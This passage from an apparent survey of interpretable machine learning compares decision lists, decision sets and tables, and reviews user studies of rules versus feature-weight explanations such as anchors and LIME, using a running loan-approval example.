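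Often many lists are about equally good. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) builds on CORELS to find every near-optimal list up to a given length. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) proves that a method for finding good decision trees can be modified so that its results include all such lists. Letham and colleagues see this as helpful because users can choose among the lists. A lender, for example, could pick the one its loan officers find most sensible. But the reason an applicant is given for a refusal then depends partly on which of several about equally good lists the lender picked.

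In *Falling Trees*, Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026) give users this choice for falling lists. They object that earlier methods, including Chen's, produced one list at a time and could not guarantee that it was the best. Their program finds all the near-optimal falling lists, as well as falling trees, which can branch.

In a comparison on 21 datasets, decision trees made fewer errors than decision lists on 18, but the lists needed fewer checks to decide positive cases on 20. On the FICO credit data, the lists misclassified 31.2% of cases and the trees 29.2%, while positive cases took an average of 2.15 checks with a list and 2.73 with a tree. The gap in error rates was much larger on a dataset of car ratings, where the lists misclassified 37.6% of cases and the trees 14.1%. These lists test only one feature per line, so lists that combine conditions might lose less accuracy.

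### What "else" adds to a rule

The main objection to lists is the one already seen with the missed-payment rule, that most rules can't be read alone. Rule 3 of the loan list reads "if the job is new, refuse", but "else" adds the condition that no earlier rule applied:

| Rule as printed | Applicants it decides | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| If debt is not high, approve | Low debt | 4 |
| Else if there is a missed payment, refuse | High debt, missed payment | 2 |
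| Else if the job is new, refuse | High debt, no missed payment, new job | 1 |
| Else approve | High debt, no missed payment, settled job | 1 |

Read alone, rule 3 seems to refuse all four combinations with a new job, but the model refuses only two of them. Spelling out the rule's full condition is also misleading, because it includes "no missed payment", which wrongly suggests that a clean record counted against the applicant. The model refuses anyone with high debt and a new job, whether or not they have missed a payment.

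The same mistake could be serious in medicine. The stroke list gives a risk of 4.6% for patients aged 70 or younger, but only if they match none of the five lines above. A 65-year-old who has had a stroke would be badly misled by that line, because the list puts their risk at 47.8% or more.

Supporters of lists can reply that nobody has to read a rule on its own. A caseworker who reaches rule 3 while working through a file has already established that the debt is high and that there is no missed payment. The rule leaves out these conditions because repeating them would waste time.

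This answer suits someone who wants to know what the model decides in one case, but it is less useful to an applicant who wants a different decision. Someone with high debt, a missed payment and a new job stops at rule 2, which mentions only the missed payment. With a clean payment record, the same applicant would go on to rule 3 and be refused for the new job. To find this out, the applicant has to read past the first match. Readers who want to know how the model treats new jobs in general also need the whole list. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether people answer such questions better with unordered rules.

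## The case for decision sets, and how they fared against lists

A decision set has no "else", so each rule has to be correct on its own. According to Lakkaraju and colleagues, this lets a reader rely on one rule without reading the others, and lets every class have its own description. In a decision list, each new rule covers a narrower group of cases, and the later classes appear only as alternatives to the earlier ones.

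A set describes every class only if it has rules for every class. The loan set has rules for refusal alone. The lender could just as well write rules for approval and refuse everyone else:

- If debt is low, approve.
- If there is no missed payment and the job is settled, approve.
- Default: refuse.

This set gives the same answers for all eight combinations, but applicant A now matches no rule. To explain the refusal, the lender has to say why each approval rule failed. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*, raise this objection to methods that learn rules for one class only. The lender can meet it by combining the two versions:

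- If debt is high and there is a missed payment, refuse.
- If debt is high and the job is new, refuse.
- If debt is low, approve.
- If there is no missed payment and the job is settled, approve.

Every applicant now matches at least one rule, and nobody matches rules for both answers, so this set doesn't need a default label or a tie-break, although sets learned from real data usually need both.

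### CN2, an early learner of unordered rules

Clark and Boswell had already complained in *Rule Induction with CN2* (1991) that a rule in a list can't be read on its own. Experts generally have to check learned rules before an organisation uses them, and a long list makes that difficult.

Clark and Boswell extended CN2, a program that learned decision lists, so that it could also learn unordered rules. For each class in turn, the new version finds a good rule, removes the examples of that class that the rule covers, and looks for another. It keeps all the examples of other classes, so it tests every rule against all of them. The list version removes every example a rule covers, so it tests later rules only on the examples that remain.

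To compare candidate rules, CN2 estimates how accurate each will be on new cases:

(n_c + 1) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of examples the rule covers, n_c is how many of them belong to the rule's class, and k is the number of classes. With two classes, a rule that correctly classifies 1,000 of the 1,001 examples it covers scores 99.8%, while one that correctly classifies all five of its examples scores 85.7%. CN2 therefore ranks a broad rule with a few errors above a narrow one that may be accurate only by chance.

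On 12 datasets, the unordered rules were on average two percentage points more accurate than the lists, but about twice as many rules were needed. Clark and Boswell suggest that the extra accuracy comes from several rules contributing to one decision. When rules for different classes apply to the same case, CN2 adds up the training examples they cover in each class and predicts the class with the largest total. Suppose a large, feathered, two-legged, flightless creature with a beak matches two bird rules and one elephant rule. The bird rules cover 33 birds and no elephants, and the elephant rule covers 2 birds and 10 elephants, so CN2 predicts "bird" by 35 examples to 10.

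If Clark and Boswell are right about the cause, the gain has a drawback for the reader, because no single rule explains a decision that depends on several rules together.

### A score with seven parts

Lakkaraju and colleagues wanted unordered rules that seldom apply to the same case. Their program first collects every combination of conditions that holds for at least 1% of the training cases, and pairs each combination with each class to make candidate rules. It then looks for the best set of these rules, using four measures of readability. Size is the number of rules in the set, and length is the number of conditions in a rule. A rule's cover is the group of cases that meet its conditions, whatever their class. The overlap of two rules is the group of cases that meet the conditions of both.

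These measures go into a score with seven parts. In the table, M is the number of condition combinations, N is the number of training cases and L is the length of the longest candidate rule.

| Part | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | M − size of the set | Fewer rules |
| f₂ | L × M − total length of the rules | Shorter rules |
| f₃ | N × M² − overlap between rules for the same class | Less repetition |
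| f₄ | N × M² − overlap between rules for different classes | Fewer conflicts |
| f₅ | Number of classes with at least one rule | A description of every class |
| f₆ | N × M − cases covered by a rule for the wrong class | More precise rules |
| f₇ | Cases covered by at least one rule for the right class | Fewer cases left to the default |

The program tries to find the set R with the highest total

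λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + … + λ₇f₇(R)

where each λ is a weight that sets how much its part matters.

Finding the best set is NP-hard. However, the score is submodular, meaning that adding a rule to a set never raises the score more than adding it to a subset of that set. For submodular scores, an existing method called smooth local search comes with a guarantee on the quality of its solution. It keeps a group of favoured rules, which starts empty, and draws random sets in which each favoured rule appears with probability 2/3 and every other rule with probability 1/3. From these draws, it estimates whether including a given rule raises or lowers the score. It adds a rule to the favoured group if the rule clearly helps, drops it if it clearly hurts, and re-estimates after each change.

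When no more changes help, the method returns a final random draw. Lakkaraju and colleagues run it twice and keep the result that scores higher. One run ends with a draw at the same probabilities as before, and the other returns every rule outside the favoured group. The expected score of the result they keep is at least about 2/5 of the best possible.

The guarantee alone can't rule out a useless set, because the large constants in the formulas count towards the score. These constants keep every part of the score from going below zero, as the theorem requires. For example, the four-rule loan set gets every case right. With its four combinations as the only candidates, all weights equal to 1, and overlap counted only between different rules, it scores 297, while a set with no rules scores 300.

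The method works in practice because of how its weights are chosen. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried many weights on 5% of their data and kept those that gave the most accurate set within certain limits. The set could have at most 15 rules, averaging at most 10 conditions each, had to include every class, and could leave no more than 15% of cases without a rule. Experiments on how the size of a set affects readers came later.

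### Accuracy and rule length

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on 86,152 defendants released on bail, 21,713 school pupils and 150,743 patients with one of six diagnoses. They compared it with CN2 and with Bayesian Rule Lists, the method of Lakkaraju and colleagues' main rivals, Letham and colleagues. On the medical data, the three methods did as follows, with accuracy on the usual ranking scale:

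| | Decision set | Bayesian Rule List | CN2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking score | 0.612 | 0.592 | 0.648 |
| Number of rules | 12 | 11 | 38 |
| Average rule length | 3.17 | 8.46 | 9.78 |
| Diagnoses with a rule | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

On the other two datasets, CN2 again did better than the decision set, which again did better than the Bayesian list. None of the methods predicted the diagnoses well. Boosted trees scored only 0.642.

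The decision set seems to have done worse than CN2 because its rules are short. When Lakkaraju and colleagues dropped the two parts of the objective that reward few and short rules, the result rose to 0.636 and the average rule length to 6.88. When they dropped the two parts that penalise overlap, the result barely changed, at 0.610. So although Clark and Boswell attributed CN2's accuracy to overlapping rules, avoiding overlap lowered the result very little here.

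The comparison of rule lengths depends on how one counts conditions. For a list, Lakkaraju and colleagues count a rule's own conditions plus those of every rule above it. In the small examples they print, the set's seven rules average 2.6 conditions, while the list's six rules average 1.7 as printed and 6.7 by the cumulative count. The cumulative count suits someone reading a late rule by itself better than someone working through one patient's file.

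One of the published figures is also inconsistent with the stated method. Another list program, CBA, produced 32 rules with a reported average length of 8.60, but the cumulative average for 32 rules would be 16.5 even with one condition per rule. The figure of 8.46 for the Bayesian list is possible, but the error is a reason not to rely heavily on the comparison.

### The user study

Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested the two formats on readers. They recruited 47 students from a data-mining course at Stanford and showed each one either a decision set or a Bayesian Rule List learned from the medical data. Each student answered 12 questions. Two asked for a written description of the patients the model would diagnose with a particular disease. The other ten were true/false and asked whether a few facts about a patient were enough to be certain of the model's diagnosis. For example, if a patient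 smokes and has a respiratory illness, can you be absolutely sure the model's answer is lung cancer?

| | Decision set | Bayesian Rule List |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Average time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Average length of a correct description | 31 words | 121 words |
| Correct true/false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Average time for a true/false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

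Two people marked each description, and Lakkaraju and colleagues left out any on which the markers disagreed. The difference in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance. The difference in writing time is less certain because it covers only correct descriptions. If half the students saw a list, the figure of 397 seconds comes from about eight answers at most.

Students with either format sometimes made the mistake of describing only one of several rules for a disease. Students with a list also forgot that a rule applies only when the earlier ones don't, or brought other diseases into the description, as in "if a patient has not been diagnosed with lung cancer". Most students described both formats as a collection of separate conditions, which is correct for a set but wrong for a list. This is the study's best evidence for decision sets, because it suggests that even readers with training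 in logic tend to overlook the "else".

We can't tell from the study how much of the gap comes from the format, though, because the set and the list came from different programs and contained different rules. The list had no rules for two rare blood cancers, while the set had rules for all six diseases. A cleaner test would print the same model in both formats, as with the loan model. Lakkaraju and colleagues also used only one dataset, and their students already knew how if-then-else statements work. An applicant who has never seen one might find a list harder still, but could also struggle with "and" and "or" in a set.

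The tasks also favoured sets. To describe everyone with depression from a list, a student has to find each depression rule and add the exceptions from all the rules above it, whereas with a set the student can copy out the depression rules. Students never had to find a diagnosis from a patient's full record, which a list makes easy. The study is therefore good evidence for using a set to show someone how a model treats a whole class, but it provides little evidence about which format better explains a single refusal.

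### When two rules conflict

The rules in a set are less independent than they look if more than one can apply to the same case. Suppose a 65-year-old smoker has a respiratory illness and a BMI of 0.3. In the example set from Lakkaraju and colleagues, this patient matches one rule for lung cancer (respiratory illness, smoker, aged 50 or over) and another for diabetes (smoker, aged 60 or over, BMI of at least 0.2). The printed rules don't show which diagnosis the model gives. The example list starts with the same lung cancer rule, so it gives lung cancer and the reader doesn't need to check the other rules.

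Lakkaraju and colleagues describe two ways to resolve such a conflict. In their introduction, they give the case the default label, but in their formal definition they use a tie-break. In their experiments, the tie-break chose the rule with the highest F1 score, which is a kind of average of a rule's precision and its recall (the share of the class's cases that the rule covers).

The choice can reverse a decision. In the earlier example where the lender adds "if the job is settled, approve" to the original loan set, applicant A matches one rule for each answer:

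| Rule that A matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If debt is high and there is a missed payment, refuse | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| If the job is settled, approve | 3/4 | 3/5 | 0.67 |

The lender refuses A under the F1 tie-break but approves A if conflicts go to the default label. CN2's method of adding up examples gives another tie, with three refusals and three approvals.

The F1 tie-break also brings back the order that decision sets were meant to remove. *PyIDS* (Filip and Kliegr, 2019), a new version of the program, applies it by sorting the rules by F1 score and using the first one that matches. This is how a decision list works, except that the reader doesn't see the order.

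With the example set, a smoker aged 55 with a respiratory illness might not get "lung cancer", because another rule could also apply and win the tie-break. With the example list, the same three facts are enough to be certain. Lakkaraju and colleagues don't report forgetting the tie-break among the mistakes that readers of sets made in the user study, so the markers probably accepted descriptions that left it out. If so, they held readers of lists to a stricter standard, since those readers had to account for every earlier rule.

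In the three datasets, the default label and the tie-break together decided between 14% and 22% of cases. Those people matched either no rule or conflicting rules, so no single rule fully explains their result. Conflicts between rules occur only in sets, but lists also have a default. In the Bayesian list, 18% of patients reached the final "else" and could learn only that no earlier rule applied. In the medical set, the default covered 13%.

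Other tie-breaks are even harder to show. In *Resolving Rule Conflicts with Double Induction*, Lindgren and Boström learn new rules from the training examples that the conflicting rules cover, then use the new rules to decide the case. An applicant would then need to see rules that aren't in the published set.

A low overlap score doesn't guarantee that the rules won't conflict on new cases either, because the program measures overlap only on the training data. Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets*, give an example about whether a friend will agree to a date. One rule predicts "no" if there is something good on television, and another predicts "yes" on a warm weekend. The rules perfectly fit the four past invitations, none of which fell on a warm weekend with good television, but they will conflict on the first such weekend.

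*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) treats conflict between rules for different classes as the most worrying fault a decision set can have. Its tests also found that Anchor, a well-known program that produces local rules called anchors for any model, doesn't prevent such conflicts. It doesn't endorse decision lists as an alternative, and leaves them out because of "the intrinsic difficulties with their explanation".

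### Later attempts to find better sets

Filip and Kliegr could not repeat the original experiments because the datasets aren't public. They confirmed that their version and the original chose the same rules for the Titanic passenger data when both used a search without random steps. With the random search that carries the 2/5 guarantee, separate runs could return quite different sets. A lender that retrained its model on the same data might therefore give a different reason to A.

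Decision sets were also slow to learn. Lakkaraju and colleagues reported learning them from hundreds of thousands of cases within minutes. Filip and Kliegr's version was much faster than the original release, but neither could handle public datasets of similar size. Filip and Kliegr tested only speed, so their results neither confirm nor undermine the published accuracy or the user study.

Other researchers replaced the local search with exact methods. *A SAT Based Approach to Learn Explainable Decision Sets* criticises earlier programs for their speed and accuracy, and for the length and overlap of their rules. It uses a SAT solver, a program that checks whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The solver checks whether a set with a given number of rules can fit the training data, and repeating this with different numbers finds the smallest such set. Ignatiev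 and colleagues report that this approach clearly outperformed the local search.

Yu and colleagues minimise the total number of conditions and class labels in a decision set, rather than the number of rules. They point out that three rules with 100 conditions each are probably harder to understand than five rules with 20 each. Someone reading about one decision also needs only one rule, so its length matters more than the number of other rules.

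That problem is harder for a solver, and Ignatiev and colleagues split it into two steps. For each class, their program first lists the rules that cover at least one training example of the class, cover no example of any other class, and have no condition to spare. It then chooses the rules that

minimise Σ sⱼbⱼ, subject to Σ aᵢⱼbⱼ ≥ 1 for every example i

where sⱼ is the number of conditions in rule j, bⱼ is 1 if the set includes rule j and 0 otherwise, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if rule j covers example i. The constraint makes sure that at least one chosen rule covers each example. With half an hour for each problem, the program solved 800 of 1,065, compared with 351 for the earlier method of Yu and colleagues. On problems that a rule-counting program could also solve, its sets had an average total size of 62, while those with the fewest rules had 116.

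Even the smaller figure is a lot to read, mainly because these sets have to fit every training example. They can still produce conflicts on new cases, a problem that Ignatiev and colleagues leave to future work.

### Total size and the length of one explanation

Exact methods also allow a fairer comparison between the formats, since similar programs can find the smallest set and the smallest list for the same data. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2020) compares the total size of each model and how much of it a reader needs to explain one case. For a set, that is the length of the rule that applies, or the average length if several rules for the same class apply. If rules for both classes apply, they all count in full, and if no rule applies, the whole set counts. For a list, the reader needs every condition from the top through the rule that decides the case.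 Each class label counts as one more item.

By this measure, the loan list has a total size of 7 and the four-rule loan set has a total size of 11. Averaged over the eight combinations, however, explaining one decision takes slightly fewer items with the set (2.56) than with the list (2.75).

Yu and colleagues found the same pattern, with a much larger gap, for models that fit the training data perfectly. It reversed when they let the models make errors in exchange for brevity:

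| | Total size, list | Total size, set | One explanation, list | One explanation, set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with no training errors | 9.1 | 23.3 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Short models with some errors | 2.4 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

The short lists had an average size of only 2.4. A list that tests one feature and gives one answer for "yes" and another for "no" already has a size of 3, so a typical list had about one condition. The order of rules hardly matters at that length, so the result doesn't show that longer lists are easier to explain than sets. Each program's average also covers only the problems it solved, so the two formats weren't always tested on the same data.

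No people took part in these tests. *Learning Optimal Decision Sets and Lists with SAT*, a longer paper on the same work, acknowledges that interpretability is subjective and measures the amount of information in an explanation instead. Counting every condition as equal work ignores the difference between reading a condition and remembering that it must be false, and the Stanford students made their mistakes when they had to remember.

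### Decision tables and redundant conditions

An earlier experiment suggests that tables may be a better way to present rules than if-then sentences. Huysmans and colleagues, in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), compared decision tables, decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several features in a formula. Participants answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with tables, and preferred them.

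A decision table for the loan model has one column for each situation the lender distinguishes:

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | Low | High | High | High |
| Missed payment | Either | Yes | No | No |
| New job | Either | Either | Yes | No |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |

Each applicant fits exactly one column of the table. The table therefore avoids conflicts, as a list does, and lets a reader start with any column, as a set does with its rules. Huysmans and colleagues didn't compare sets with lists directly, so their result doesn't favour either. But it suggests that a lender should consider a table before choosing between them, at least for a model small enough to fit on a page.

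However, the third column contains a redundant condition, "no missed payment". Rule 3 of the loan list also contains it when written out in full, as does the matching path through a decision tree.

Such conditions are common. In *From Decision Trees to Explained Decision Sets*, Huang and Marques-Silva learned trees from 44 datasets and found that about a quarter of the conditions on their paths were redundant. In some trees, more than 70% of the conditions on a single path were unnecessary. One path in their example of a published tree for diagnosing a severe form of meningitis tests a patient's age, a rash, a stiff neck, vomiting and a feature called "zone", but age and zone alone determine the diagnosis. A doctor who read the whole path could easily think that the other three signs mattered. Huang and Marques-Silva note that other researchers have found the same problem in decision lists.

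They turn the tree into a decision set. For each path, the program checks one condition at a time to see whether the tree's decision could change if that feature were free to take any value. If not, the program drops the condition. The shortened paths become the rules. In the third situation above, freeing either the debt or the job could lead to an approval, so the program keeps both conditions. Freeing the payment record changes nothing, so the program drops that condition, which leaves "if debt is high and the job is new, refuse". In the last situation, the program drops "high debt" and keeps "if there is no missed payment and the job is settled, approve".

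Applying this procedure to all four situations produces the four-rule loan set. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the resulting set always gives the same answers as the tree, with no conflicts and no need for a default label. Two rules with different answers can never apply to the same case, because each rule alone guarantees the tree's answer.

This removes the main objection to decision sets, but the sets can still be large. Those in their experiments had an average of 66 rules with about six conditions each, and few people would read a whole set. But an applicant who wanted to know why they were refused would need only one rule that applied to their case, and could trust it without reading the others.

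## Which format helps people predict or change the model's answer

Experiments that compare rules with feature contributions have produced conflicting results. Rules did better in 2018 and 2019, and contributions did better in 2020. In 2026 the result depended on the data, the task and whether readers could still see the explanation. Much of the conflict arises because the experimenters asked people to do different things.

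### Whether readers may answer "I don't know"

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) compared anchors with LIME, which the same researchers had introduced two years earlier. The participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. They worked with two models, one that predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and one that predicted whether the police will re-arrest a released prisoner. Each student saw anchors for one model and LIME explanations for the other. For each model, the student looked at ten predictions, then predicted the model's answers for ten new people. The student predicted ten more answers after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing a second.

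Ribeiro and colleagues told the students to answer only if they were very confident, and to choose "I don't know" otherwise. The last column of the table counts half of the unanswered cases as correct, as if students had answered them by tossing a coin.

| Dataset and explanations seen | Format | Cases answered | Answers correct | Seconds per case | Score with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
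| Income, one | LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 28.5 | 66% |
| Income, one | Anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 13.0 | 72% |
| Income, two | LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 37.8 | 81% |
| Income, two | Anchor | 62.3% | 87.4% | 10.5 | 73% |
| Re-arrest, one | LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 24.6 | 77% |
| Re-arrest, one | Anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | 14.4 | 62% |
| Re-arrest, two | LIME | 63.1% | 72.9% | 24.4 | 64% |
| Re-arrest, two | Anchor | 45.4% | 95.8% | 19.2 | 71% |

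Students shown anchors were faster in every comparison, and at least 87% of their answers were correct. Accuracy with LIME ranged from 68% to 98%, but students shown LIME explanations answered far more cases, and on the income data they were slightly more accurate after two explanations. If unanswered cases are scored as random guesses between two answers, each format is more accurate in two comparisons.

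Anchors encourage caution because a reader can see where they apply. Applicant A's anchor, "if debt is high and there is a missed payment, refuse", covers two of the eight combinations in the loan example. A careful reader would predict the model's answer correctly for those two and say "I don't know" for the other six.

A's LIME list has no such boundary. If a total above one half counts as a refusal, the list gives the right answer for all eight combinations. For example, someone with high debt, a clean payment record and a new job gets 0.63 (the starting value of −0.15 plus 0.78 for high debt) and is indeed refused. But a reader can't tell from the list that it works for cases so unlike A's, and with a less regular model it might not.

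The better format therefore depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. A caseworker who can pass a doubtful file to a colleague may prefer a few reliable answers, but an applicant deciding whether to apply again has to guess one way or the other.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes an experiment in which 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics had no "I don't know" option. The experimenters chose cases so that the model was right on half of them. Otherwise students could have done well by guessing who really earns more than $50,000, since an accurate model is usually right.

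In the forward simulation task, students studied 16 examples of the model's predictions and then predicted its answers for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and took the test again. The experimenters kept the explained cases separate from the test cases because an explanation can give away the answer, as when a LIME explanation includes the predicted probability. In the counterfactual task, students predicted the model's answers for altered cases, first without explanations and then with them.

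Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted about 71% of the model's answers on the income data. Across both tasks, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 20.1) and anchors raised it by 5.0 (−3.6 to 13.6). Only LIME's gain was statistically significant. The intervals overlap so much that the experiment is evidence that LIME helped, but not that it helped more than anchors. The samples were also tiny, with as few as three complete tests for some combinations of method and data.

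The results by task, which also include a set of film reviews, show no clear winner either. In the counterfactual task, the gains were 5.3 points for LIME and 5.7 for anchors, and neither was significant. Anchors are weak in this task because they describe when the model's answer will stay the same. In one review, the anchor for a positive verdict was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced it with "teary", so the anchor no longer applied and students had to guess. Likewise, A's anchor no longer applies without the missed payment, but this alone doesn't mean that the lender would approve the loan.

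Students also rated each explanation, but their ratings did not predict whether they then answered correctly. This weakens another result from the 2018 study, in which 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

### Who does the arithmetic

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) reported a much larger experiment, whose results favoured rules. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried. Each participant was given a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. For each model, participants worked out its answer for one case, then said what the answer would be after a small change to that case.

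| Correct answers out of 930 | Original case | Changed case | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Guessing would have given 50% on each case. The tree's lead over logistic regression was far too large to be due to chance, but the two formats demanded different kinds of work. The tree was an ordinary flowchart. The logistic regression was a worksheet on which people multiplied each value by its weight, added the results and a constant, and then calculated

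1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total))

Participants answered "yes" if the formula's result was at least 0.5. This happens exactly when the total is at least zero, so anyone who knew that could have skipped the formula, but the worksheet required everyone to use it.

With a list of feature contributions, the software has already done the multiplication, so the reader only has to compare or add the results. The experiment is therefore good evidence against asking people to run a logistic regression by hand, but much weaker evidence against showing them its contributions.

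Trees also became harder to follow as they grew. Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer needs to reach an answer, and people made more mistakes on trees when the count was higher. In one of their examples, one case needs 17 operations to reach an answer five levels down the tree, while another needs 32 to reach an answer ten levels down. People would probably also make more mistakes on a long decision list when a case matches only a late rule.

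The models used invented data with features called "a" and "b", so nobody could draw on knowledge of the subject. People could also see the whole model as they answered, which tests whether they can follow it but not whether they remember how it works.

### Rules and weights with equal fidelity

Rawshan, Wang and Lim controlled for more of these differences. They trained one neural network to grade wines and another to separate edible from poisonous mushrooms. They labelled the answers "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. They explained each network with two surrogate models. A decision tree two or three questions deep supplied the rules, and a linear formula with three or six non-zero factors supplied the weights.

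The 340 participants saw rules, weights, or one of the two chosen at random on each trial. In the first session, they predicted the network's answer for 40 cases, some with the explanation in view and some from memory, and were told the right answer after each one. In the second session, they tried to reverse the network's answer on another 40 cases by changing one feature. The researchers picked cases on which each surrogate agreed with the network 90% of the time, so a person who followed either explanation perfectly would have scored about 90% in the first session.

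These were the clearest differences between the formats:

| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, mushrooms, explanation in view | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict, wine, from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Change the answer, wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

On the mushroom data, people who could see the rules came much closer to the 90% ceiling than people who could see the weights. Both surrogates agreed with the network equally often on these cases, so the gap reflects how people used them. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because the mushroom tree was slightly smaller than the wine tree, with two fewer end points, and because the mushroom data had more nonlinear relationships.

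People given rules were much less accurate when they had to work from memory. Their accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. People given weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view, and the researchers conclude that weights are easier to internalise. On mushrooms, though, the weights group scored only 65.6% even with the weights in view, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Some of them may not have been using the weights at all.

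The "from memory" scores also measure more than memory of the explanation, because everyone got feedback after each prediction and could learn from it directly, and no group went without explanations. The results may also be too optimistic for the general public, because the researchers excluded another 300 people, nearly half of those who took a short comprehension test, for failing it.

### How people reasoned with each format

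To find out what readers were doing, Rawshan and colleagues had first asked 24 students to think aloud while they used the explanations. They identified seven strategies:

| Task | Format | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Weights | Multiplies the most important values by their weights and makes a rough total |
| Predict | Weights | Skips the multiplication and judges from which features look high or low |
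| Predict | Rules | Follows the tree from the top, comparing one value with one threshold at a time |
| Change | Weights | Divides the total by one feature's weight to find how far to move that feature |
| Change | Weights | Moves an influential feature until the balance seems to tip |
| Change | Rules | Moves a feature across a threshold, usually at the top or bottom of the path |
| Change | Either | Repeats a change made in an earlier case |

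Students who calculated a total rarely used every feature. One looked mainly at a mushroom's height and width plus the constant, while another ignored wine features whose contributions were fractions. This worked when the total was far from zero, but one student found it hard to decide when it was close to zero. Other students remembered only whether each weight was positive or negative. One reasoned that a mushroom's width was very high and width had a negative weight, so the answer was probably Type 1.

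Rules led to more uniform reasoning. One student classified a wine as Type 2 by checking first that its alcohol content of 13 was above 11, then that its vinegar taint was below 0.56, and then that its sulphates value of 0.77 was above 0.5. This procedure was error-prone without the tree in view. One student compared a value with 0.56 instead of the correct threshold of 0.72, and another sometimes couldn't remember which feature came next.

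In the counterfactual task, one student calculated that a mushroom's total had to fall by 290. Height had a weight of 90, so reducing it by a little over 3 would be enough. Students couldn't do this calculation without seeing the weights, but they could still change a feature they remembered as important. With rules, the easiest approach was to remember the threshold at the top of the tree and move that feature's value across it.

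### Memory and effort

Rawshan and colleagues built these strategies into a computer model of a reader. The model stores each weight as a separate memory. For each question in the tree, it stores the feature, the threshold and the branches that follow. Every memory has an activation

A = ln(Σ 1/√tⱼ) − m + ε

where tⱼ is the time since the reader's j-th use of it, m counts mismatches with what the reader is trying to recall, and ε is random noise. The reader recalls the memory only if its activation is above a threshold. Suppose there are no mismatches and no noise. A number the reader used 4 and 25 seconds ago has an activation of ln(1/2 + 1/5), or about −0.4. One the reader used once, 100 seconds ago, has ln(1/10), or about −2.3, and is easier to forget.

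This helps explain why people forgot the rules. Readers get less practice with the lower questions in a tree, because they use them only when a case leads there. A mistake at any point can also send them down the wrong branch. If someone remembers each of three questions correctly 90% of the time, independently, they remember the whole path only 73% of the time. With weights, a person who forgets one can still use the others, and the total often keeps the same sign.

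To choose a strategy, the simulated reader weighs accuracy against time:

V = U − γT

The model of how readers use an explanation weighs the chance of matching the network's answer against the expected time, with a penalty for each second. In the wine simulations with the explanation in view, following the rules matched the network's answer 72.1% of the time and took 8.7 seconds. Judging from the general direction of the weights matched it 75.5% of the time and took 11.2 seconds. Using the weights therefore adds 3.4 percentage points of accuracy and 2.5 seconds, so the rules are the better choice for a reader who would give up more than about 1.4 points to save a second. When the researchers fitted the model to people who saw both formats, it mostly selected the rules.

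These times are partly assumptions, because the researchers set one second for each item the reader looks up and two seconds for each mental calculation, and did not try to match people's response times closely. They also fitted the model to each participant's answers before comparing it with the group results. On the prediction task, the model's group averages were typically within about two percentage points of the participants' averages. This close fit makes the account plausible but doesn't prove that people reasoned this way.

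The instructions may also help explain the result on wine. The tutorial for weights suggested focusing on features that usually make large contributions. It gave the example that high vinegar taint usually means Type 1 unless alcohol or sulphates are also high. The tutorial for rules had no such tip. The weights group was therefore given a short, memorable summary of how the wine network behaves, which was itself a rule with exceptions. This may account for some of the group's advantage when answering from memory.

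### Why rules did badly at changing the answer

People did poorly with both formats when they had to reverse the network's answer for a wine, but they did worse with rules (26.8% against 43.6%). There was no significant difference on mushrooms.

One likely cause is that the wine tree's thresholds were in the wrong places. A surrogate can match a network's answers on 90% of the original cases and still be wrong about where the answer changes. For example, if the tree's threshold for alcohol is 11% but the network changes its answer for a particular wine only at 11.6%, someone who raises the alcohol from 10.8% to 11.1% has followed the tree's rule correctly without changing the network's answer.

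The simulations support this explanation. When simulated readers used the wine tree, moving a feature across a threshold changed the tree's answer 61% of the time but the network's only 33%. The two strategies for weights changed the linear formula's answer 56% and 57% of the time, and the network's 50% and 47%. Simulated readers therefore did at least as well with rules as with weights at changing the answer of the surrogate they used, and the large loss came from the mismatch between the tree and the network.

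People with rules also made smaller changes, probably because they aimed just past the thresholds they remembered. The researchers had encouraged this in the interviews by telling students to change the feature "as little as possible". The simulated readers succeeded more often when they moved values further past the boundary.

Some failures were unrelated to thresholds. The researchers estimate that people shown rules repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials. This was quick but usually failed, because a change that works for one wine may not work for another.

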